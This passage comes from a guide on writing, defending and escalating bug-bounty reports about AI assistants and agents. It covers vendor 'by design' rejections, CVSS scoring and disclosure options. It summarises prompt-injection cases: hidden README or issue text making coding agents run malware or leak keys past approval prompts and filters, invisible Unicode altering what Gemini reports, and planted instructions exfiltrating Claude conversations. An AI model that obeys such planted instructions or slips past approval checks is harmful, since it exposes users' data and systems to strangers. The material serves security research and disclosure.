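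Before submitting, the researcher should repeat the attack by following the written steps exactly, as Google's *Help us quickly reproduce the bug* and Mozilla's *Web Bug Bounty FAQ* advise. With an AI product, it is best to do this from a new test account, in case the attack depends on a saved memory or setting that the steps leave out.

### Common faults

#### Speculation presented as a result

The easiest way to avoid this is to use the past tense for what happened in the test and to label everything else as untested. If the test showed that "the attacker received a marker message," then "the attacker can read the company's payroll" is still a prediction, even if it is a good one. In *How to use AI for improved vulnerability report writing* on Intigriti's blog, Ayoub (2026) warns that speculative impact slows triage and can lead reviewers to assign the wrong severity.

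#### Padding written by AI

Ayoub compares two reports of the same access control flaw, both written by Claude. The worse one spends a long paragraph explaining the type of flaw, where two sentences would do, and includes speculative attacks and a proof of concept that may be untested. GitHub objects that such padding buries the finding and slows the reviewer down.

A chatbot used to tidy up a report can introduce errors. Ayoub warns that it may alter a working proof of concept or write steps that do not match the product. It may also produce a demonstration that runs but does not prove the vulnerability, such as an attack on a firewall whose rules were never switched on. For ExampleMail, this could be a script that connects the model ExampleMail uses to a home-made forwarding tool. The model might well follow the instructions in the hostile message, but the test would bypass ExampleMail's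 own checks, so it could not show whether they work.

If an AI agent found the flaw, the vendor may want to know how. The Eclipse Foundation's *The Vulnerability Report Is Dead. Long Live the Prompt!* proposes that such reports include the prompt, the model and its version, the tools the agent could use, the number of runs, and whether anyone verified the result independently. It argues that a polished report can hide failed attempts and present guesses as facts. These details are most useful when the vendor has little other evidence. Someone who has reproduced the attack 17 times has already addressed the main doubt, which is whether the flaw is real, and can put the prompt in an attachment to keep the report short.

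#### Video without text

GitHub accepts videos but also requires written steps. It takes longer to respond to reports whose steps are only on video, and may close them as Not Applicable. Apple asks for a high-quality video for some flaws, such as lock screen bypasses, but still requires a numbered list of steps. It also asks researchers to attach their files instead of linking to them. Intigriti generally forbids outside file-sharing services because they could leak the flaw, and Ayoub notes that chatbots sometimes suggest using one anyway.

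Written steps matter more now that software reads many reports before a person does. In one test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-5 wrongly rejected a valid report because the text was brief and the model could not watch the video that contained the evidence. It got the answer right only after it received an older report that described the same problem in words. The software company Splunk uses an AI tool that prepares verdicts for its engineers and records what the attacker needs beforehand, the exact steps, and the sensitive operation the attack reaches. Stating these in the report makes them easy for both software and people to find.

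#### Several flaws in one report

If the ExampleMail researcher also finds that shared calendars reveal private events, that flaw needs a separate report. Different engineers may have to fix it, and a reviewer who rejects one finding could close the other along with it. Mage One, a small e-commerce vendor, asks in its bounty *Guidelines* for one vulnerability per report unless the researcher needs to combine several to show impact. Apple likewise wants a chain of flaws in a single report, with everything needed to run the chain.

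If the same hostile message can also make the assistant delete mail, it is less clear whether to file one report or two. The password check would stop the forwarding but not the deletion, which suggests two. But if ExampleMail could prevent both by stopping the assistant from changing anything while it reads a stranger's message, it might treat them as one flaw and pay once. The researcher can reasonably put both in one report, demonstrate each separately and let ExampleMail decide whether to split them.

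#### Severity without reasons

The weak report calls the flaw critical and leaves the reviewer to work out why. Under CVSS 3.1, the strong report could support this vector:

AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:L/A:N

The vulnerability scores 8.2, which is High. Confidentiality is High because the attacker receives all new mail, including reset links, and integrity is Low because the attacker only adds a rule. The researcher rated the attack as needing no user interaction, but the reviewer may disagree because the victim has to ask for a summary. Counting that request would lower the score to 7.1, which is still High, so the researcher can cover the point in one sentence.

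Some vendors do not use the CVSS score. GitHub sets rewards by its own severity guidelines, and at least two of its engineers must agree on the severity before it pays. The reasons behind the score are still useful to these vendors because they describe what the attacker needs and gets.

### Checking the draft and answering the reviewer

HackerOne offers researchers an AI tool that checks a draft before submission. According to HackerOne, it looks at the steps, the expected and actual behaviour, the impact, the scope and the severity, and leaves any changes to the researcher. It can catch a missing section, but the researcher still has to make sure the evidence is real.

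A reviewer may respond to even a good report by saying that it shows no clear impact. Bugcrowd has processed thousands of requests to reconsider a decision that amount to telling the reviewer to look again. It recommends restating the impact in different words, even if it seems obvious. In its example reply, it explains that the exposed data includes recent customers' names and addresses. It also mentions possible fines and identity theft, which are less certain and would be easier for a reviewer to dismiss.

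For ExampleMail, the researcher could usefully reply that the attacker's inbox received a copy of a message sent only to the victim, and that the copy is in the attached file. If the reviewer's attempt failed, the researcher could ask when it was made and whether the forwarding settings showed a new rule. Ayoub advises against letting a chatbot write these replies, because it may give wrong information or not answer the reviewer's question.

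## When the vendor says the behaviour is by design

ExampleMail might accept that its assistant created the forwarding rule and that a stranger received the victim's mail, but still close the report. It could reply that the user asked the assistant to read the inbox, that the assistant acts on what it reads, and that users should check their own settings. Sending another copy of the stolen message would not answer this argument, because ExampleMail already accepts what happened.

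A vendor may use the same label for behaviour it considers by design and for reports with unclear impact, so the two rejections can look the same to the researcher. Better evidence can reopen the report if the reviewer has not seen the harm. If the vendor accepts the harm but denies responsibility for it, the researcher has to show that the vendor had promised to prevent it.

Some replies leave the reason unclear. In February 2026 GitHub told the security company PromptArmor that it had validated a report on Copilot's command-line tool, and that the flaw was "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk". GitHub may think the harm is small, or that users should prevent it. The researcher should ask the vendor which it means before gathering more evidence.

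### GitHub's shared-responsibility argument

GitHub has published an unusually full version of the argument that users are responsible. It runs in four steps:

1. The user chose to interact with the attacker's content, for example by cloning a repository (copying a project's files to their own computer) or asking an AI tool to analyse it.
2. By doing so, the user decided to trust the content.
3. That decision is the security boundary, so the attack did not bypass any of GitHub's controls.
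4. The user is therefore responsible for the result.

GitHub applies this to prompt injection in content that "the user chose to feed to an AI tool". It hosts over 600 million repositories, some of them harmful, and expects users to judge which ones to trust. This is reasonable for ordinary code. Someone who downloads and runs a stranger's program takes a well-known risk, and GitHub could hardly treat every malicious program on its site as a flaw in the site.

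The argument that users trust content because they chose it is much weaker. People often open content to find out whether they can trust it. GitHub itself tells users to review content before executing it, and asking an assistant to explain an unfamiliar project is one way to do that.

GitHub makes an exception for attacks that bypass "an actual security control" and affect users who have not actively trusted malicious content. A researcher relying on this exception should show both, which is easier in some situations than others. Three situations are common.

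#### A cloned repository

PromptArmor's *GitHub Copilot CLI Downloads and Executes Malware* describes a user who clones an unfamiliar project and asks Copilot for help with it. A hidden instruction in the project's README makes Copilot download and run malware.

The user did choose the project, but the attack also bypassed a control. According to its documentation, Copilot asks for approval before it contacts an outside website, and the user was relying on that whatever they thought of the project. PromptArmor first confirmed that the control worked by requesting a harmless page, which triggered an approval prompt. The malicious command triggered no prompt because it was wrapped inside another command that Copilot treats as safe.

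GitHub closed the report within a day. It did not mention the user's choice to clone the repository, but that choice would probably still disqualify the attack under GitHub's published rule. More evidence of harm would have added little, since PromptArmor had already shown malware running.

Anthropic, by contrast, accepted a similar report about its coding agent. *Claude Code*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes an attack that also started from an instruction in a project file and sent data out through pre-approved network commands. Anthropic rated the flaw 7.1 (High), fixed it in 11 days and gave it a CVE number. The two attacks were not identical, but the vendors' different responses suggest that who is responsible for a cloned project depends partly on each vendor's policy.

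#### An unsolicited email

People don't choose the emails they receive. Someone who asks an assistant to summarise their inbox has decided to use the product, and it would be odd to treat that as trust in every sender. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, the Copilot email leak, even though the victim had asked Copilot a question.

GitHub could still argue that the user chose to connect an assistant to a mailbox that strangers can write to. That argument is fair if the vendor tells users to expect such attacks. It is less convincing if the vendor advertises the assistant for reading mail, because users then can't get the advertised benefit without the risk.

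The researcher still has to name the control that failed. In the ExampleMail report, it was the password check on forwarding.

#### A web page the agent opened

An agent that browses the web can reach pages its user has never heard of. In July, Willison (2026) described an attack in which a website got Claude to look for a user's profile by opening links one letter at a time. The links spelled out personal information, which gave the researchers the user's name, home city and employer.

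The user may have picked the first page, but Claude opened the others because it followed instructions on the site. The user could not have reviewed the site properly either, because it showed the malicious text only to Claude and a different page to anyone using an ordinary browser. Anthropic did not call this the user's responsibility. It stopped the tool from following links found in pages it had fetched, but paid no bounty, saying it had already found the problem internally.

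### Rehberger's report on Claude

In October 2025, Rehberger reported that a malicious document could make Claude send a user's private files to an attacker. Anthropic had recently let Claude's code tool connect to the internet. The default setting allowed only a short list of sites, mostly suppliers of software packages, but the list also included Anthropic's service for developers.

Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* explains how the attack used that service. The user asked Claude to summarise the document, and hidden instructions made Claude save the user's latest conversation to a file. Claude then uploaded the file with the attacker's access key instead of the user's, so it arrived in the attacker's account. Each upload could contain up to 30 megabytes.

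The demonstration showed the attacker's account with no files, the victim's conversation, the request for a summary, and then Rehberger opening the stolen file in the attacker's account. The attack had worked on the first try, then failed for some time until he reworked the instructions. He does not give a success rate.

Rehberger reported the flaw through HackerOne on 25 October. The ticket was closed an hour later as out of scope, on the grounds that it was a model safety issue. Rehberger disagreed, writing: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." On 30 October, Anthropic confirmed that such leaks were in scope and that the report should not have been closed. According to Rehberger, it blamed a "process hiccup".

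The reviewer had put the report in the wrong category. The evidence already showed private data reaching an attacker, so describing the impact more clearly would probably not have changed the first decision. A title that mentioned the stolen conversation might have helped, as might a sentence saying that the network setting had failed to keep data in, which is plainly a security problem.

SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic contacted Rehberger after he had published. Anthropic may have taken a second look because of the publication, but it could also have found the error on its own within those five days.

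Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that Claude could be tricked into sending data to third parties, and advised users to watch it and stop it if it did something unexpected. A vendor could use such a warning to argue that the user accepted the risk. Rehberger answered that users might reasonably think the default setting was safe. He also proposed a fix that would let the code tool communicate only with the logged-in user's account. In May, Willison (2026) noted that an article on how Claude's products are isolated included this route among the risks "they missed".

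### Russell's findings on Copilot

In January 2026 the engineer John Russell published what he considered four vulnerabilities in Microsoft Copilot. TecnetOne's *Copilot and Prompt Injection* lists direct and indirect prompt injection that revealed the system prompt, a way round file upload limits, and the ability to run commands in Copilot's isolated Linux environment. The upload method disguised a forbidden file as plain text, which Copilot could turn back into the original file during the chat.

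Microsoft closed the cases. According to TecnetOne, Microsoft found that the behaviour crossed no defined security boundary, affected only the user's own session, and gave no unauthorised access to data or higher privileges.

Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude refused the same inputs. A comparison with a rival can show that a fix is feasible, so this is a good answer to the commentators who said that no language model could avoid the problem. It does not answer Microsoft, whose stated reason was that nobody else was affected, because such a comparison cannot show that anyone needs a fix.

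Evidence of clearer impact could have changed this result, if such impact existed. The leaked prompt and the commands needed to give access to something protected, and the disguised file needed to harm someone other than the person who uploaded it. According to TecnetOne, OWASP also sees a risk when a leaked prompt enforces security rules. The indirect injection was the most promising finding to test further, because it already involved a stranger's document, which might have made Copilot leak the reader's data. Without such a result, Microsoft's decision followed its published rules, whether or not those rules are strict enough.

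Microsoft patched another Copilot flaw on 13 January, about a week after Russell's disclosure. TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes how a single link could hijack a session in the consumer version. Varonis, which found the flaw, had reported it the previous August. HackingPassion's *Microsoft Patches Copilot Vulnerability That Leaked Data with One Click* (2026) explains that the link carried a ready-made prompt, and that the attacker's server then sent follow-up questions about the victim's location, recent files and plans. The theft could continue after the victim closed the tab.

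HackingPassion presents the two cases together as evidence that Microsoft wrongly dismisses researchers. But they differ in the way Microsoft said mattered, because Reprompt gave a stranger someone else's data and Russell's findings, as reported, did not.

### FireTail's report on hidden characters in Gemini

FireTail, a security company, tested whether chatbots would read invisible characters from Unicode, the standard that gives every letter and symbol a number. Most programs don't display these characters, but a model may still process them as text.

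*ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by the researcher vict0ni, describes a calendar invitation whose visible title was "Meeting", but Gemini read out a longer title that called the meeting optional. In further tests, hidden text changed the description, the link and the organiser, and one invitation presented Barack Obama as the sender. The victim did not have to accept the invitation before Gemini read it.

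FireTail told Google about the attack on 18 September 2025 and received a "no action" reply, according to Cyber Security News. FireTail then published its findings. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google's view, as FireTail relayed it, that the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning it works by deceiving a person.

Google accepts that Gemini could mislead the user, but attributes the harm to what the user does next. Users can protect themselves from deception only if they can see something suspicious. Here, the calendar showed an ordinary meeting, and the false details came from the assistant the user relied on to describe it. Reviewing the content before interacting with it, as GitHub advises, would not have helped.

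It is uncertain whether showing the impact more clearly would have changed Google's decision. FireTail could have followed the attack further, from the false link to a test page that collected a marker password. But Google had already considered deception, so it might have dismissed this as another example. A stronger test would have used the hidden text to make Gemini act or send data without deceiving anyone. Google had fixed an attack of that kind earlier in 2025, in which Nassi and colleagues used invitations to make Gemini open windows.

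FireTail's comparison with other products is more useful than Russell's, because FireTail's attack already had a victim other than the attacker. ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove the hidden characters, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable. This suggests Google could have removed the characters too, with little effect on anyone who types normally.

### Two later disputes

In April 2026 the researcher Aonan Guan published an attack that stole access keys through AI agents on GitHub. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces his account. The attacker writes instructions in an issue (a task or bug description) or in the title of a pull request (a proposed change to a project). An agent reads the instructions while doing its normal work and posts the project's keys where the attacker can collect them. Guan and two researchers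 from Johns Hopkins University tested the attack on products from three vendors.

| Product | Vendor's response | Bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Anthropic rated it 9.4 (Critical), blocked one command and added warnings to the documentation | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | Google accepted the report | $1,337 |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | GitHub closed the report as Informative, then reopened it | $500 |

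Anthropic also said that its tool was "not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". So a vendor can rate a consequence as critical and still limit its responsibility for the cause. Guan pointed out that blocking one command left other ways to get the same keys.

In the Copilot attack, the instructions were in a part of the issue that GitHub's website hides. A project member saw a harmless request and assigned it to Copilot, which leaked four keys. GitHub first replied that this was a known problem and that it could not reproduce the result.

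Guan responded with evidence that a security control had failed, rather than by describing worse harm. He extracted the relevant code from the product and showed that GitHub had written a filter to keep these keys away from the commands Copilot runs. The attack had got past that filter, a scan for leaked keys and a limit on network connections. This evidence led GitHub to reopen the report and pay Guan $500, though it still called the problem an "architectural limitation" that it had identified before.

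The security company OX had less success the same month when it complained to Anthropic about MCP, the standard Anthropic created for connecting AI models to tools. Anthropic's MCP software can start a program on the user's computer from a command in a settings file. If a product lets strangers influence that setting, they can run their own commands. *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that OX's team ran commands this way on six live platforms.

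Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and said that developers who build on MCP are responsible for checking the input. OX had already shown about as much impact as a researcher can, so demonstrating the problem on a seventh platform would have made no difference. The two disagreed about who should fix the problem. Anthropic can reasonably say that each developer knows which settings strangers can reach. OX can reply that one change to the shared software would protect every product built on it. OX sells protection against the problem, but that doesn't make its argument wrong.

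Other vendors gave OX similar answers. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* quotes Cursor as calling the behaviour "By design" because a user has to approve changes to the settings file. It adds that Anthropic later changed its security guidance to recommend caution with this kind of connection.

### Whether vendors ask for too much proof

One criticism of GitHub's demand for "real exploitation" is that it pushes researchers to go further than is safe. A researcher who finds that an assistant can reach a server it shouldn't may feel obliged to open the files there as proof. That could expose real people's data and break the rules that protect the researcher.

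Many programmes have a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* includes one in its terms, and CISA's template tells agencies to treat research that follows the policy in good faith as authorised. A safe harbour covers only what the vendor can permit, so it does not bind another company whose server the agent reached or a customer whose data the researcher read.

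In the United States, unauthorised access to a computer can be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A 2022 Justice Department policy directs prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but it is not a law and does not stop a company from suing. Other countries have different rules. A researcher should save a copy of the programme's terms on the day of the test and get legal advice before testing someone else's live system.

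Critics can also object that vendors will miss early warnings. A researcher may see that a design is dangerous before anyone has worked out a complete attack, but GitHub would treat a report of the danger as incomplete. An attacker may already have a working exploit by the time someone can report one.

GitHub replies that it receives too many weak reports, and that some programmes facing the same problem have closed. If reviewers read every theoretical report with equal care, they would reach the working attacks later. GitHub can still award merchandise for warnings that lead to a fix.

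The volume of reports justifies demanding evidence, but not full exploitation. If reporters have to show a marker record moving between two test accounts, reviewers can quickly reject invented flaws without putting anyone's data at risk. Volume also doesn't explain why a vendor closes a report after confirming it. GitHub had already spent the time to validate PromptArmor's finding, so its decision to close the report was about policy.

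### What a rejected researcher can do

#### Answer the stated reason

The researcher should reply once, addressing the reason the vendor gave with evidence the reviewer has not seen. If the reviewer could not reproduce the attack, a log of 20 attempts and the exact product version may help. If the vendor says only the user's own session is affected, the researcher needs to test the attack with a second account. Resending the same evidence with a higher severity rating is likely to annoy the reviewer.

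If the vendor says the behaviour is intended, the most useful evidence is usually the vendor's own documentation, settings or code. Guan used the product's code, but a licence may forbid reverse engineering, so the researcher should check the terms first. Quoting a public help page where the vendor promises an approval prompt avoids that risk.

#### Ask which boundary the vendor recognises

A researcher who cannot tell why the vendor denies responsibility can ask a question with a clear answer. For ExampleMail, the researcher might ask, "Should the assistant be able to add a forwarding address without the account password?"

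If ExampleMail says no, the report already shows that it can. If it says yes, the password check protects much less than users probably assume, and the researcher has a written answer to quote. The question also helps if the reviewer has misread the report, because to answer it they have to look at the control instead of the technique.

#### Go to a coordinator

CERT/CC can contact a vendor on a researcher's behalf, and is most useful when the vendor does not answer or when several vendors share a flaw. FireTail's hidden characters affected three companies' chatbots, and Guan's attack worked on three vendors' agents. In such cases, a coordinator can notify all the affected vendors at once and help them agree on a publication date.

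CERT/CC normally gives vendors 45 days before it publishes, though it can change the period. It does not take every case and cannot order a vendor to fix anything. A vendor that has already refused may give CERT/CC the same answer, but CERT/CC may still publish its own account.

#### Request a CVE identifier

A CVE identifier is a public number that lets customers and security tools refer to the same vulnerability. Many large vendors assign these numbers for their own products, so a researcher usually has to request one from the company that rejected the report. If it refuses, the researcher can appeal to the organisation that oversees the vendor within the CVE programme. The request should explain which security policy the flaw violates. A published record may be marked as disputed by the vendor.

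Even a vendor that pays for a report may not issue a CVE number. Claw Times, citing The Register, reports that none of the three vendors issued one for Guan's findings. After Anthropic's refusal, OX instead reported the problem to the makers of products built on MCP. It listed ten affected products with CVE identifiers but only three as patched, so a CVE number gives users a warning but doesn't guarantee a fix.

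#### Publish after giving notice

Publishing the finding can warn users and may lead the vendor to look at the report again, as it perhaps did for Rehberger, but it can also teach attackers the method. The researcher should read the programme's terms before publishing, because the vendor may withdraw payment or legal protection if they publish without permission.

The researcher should then tell the vendor what they intend to publish and when. OX did this, and Anthropic raised no objection. If the vendor is working on a fix, the researcher may want to give it more time. En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), which describes an attack that spreads through Word documents, was published after a 90-day notice period that its author extended twice, to 144 days. Microsoft had received the steps, videos and exact prompts at the start.

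A vendor that calls the behaviour intended isn't working on a fix, so there is less reason to wait that long to publish. Users are still exposed, so the article should tell them which setting to change or which feature to avoid. Rehberger described his attack but left out the exact instructions that made it work. PromptArmor published one working command and withheld the details of other flaws that GitHub had not fixed.

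The article should quote the vendor's reason exactly and give the dates of the report and the reply. It should also state which version the researcher tested, because a vendor may quietly change behaviour it has defended as intended.
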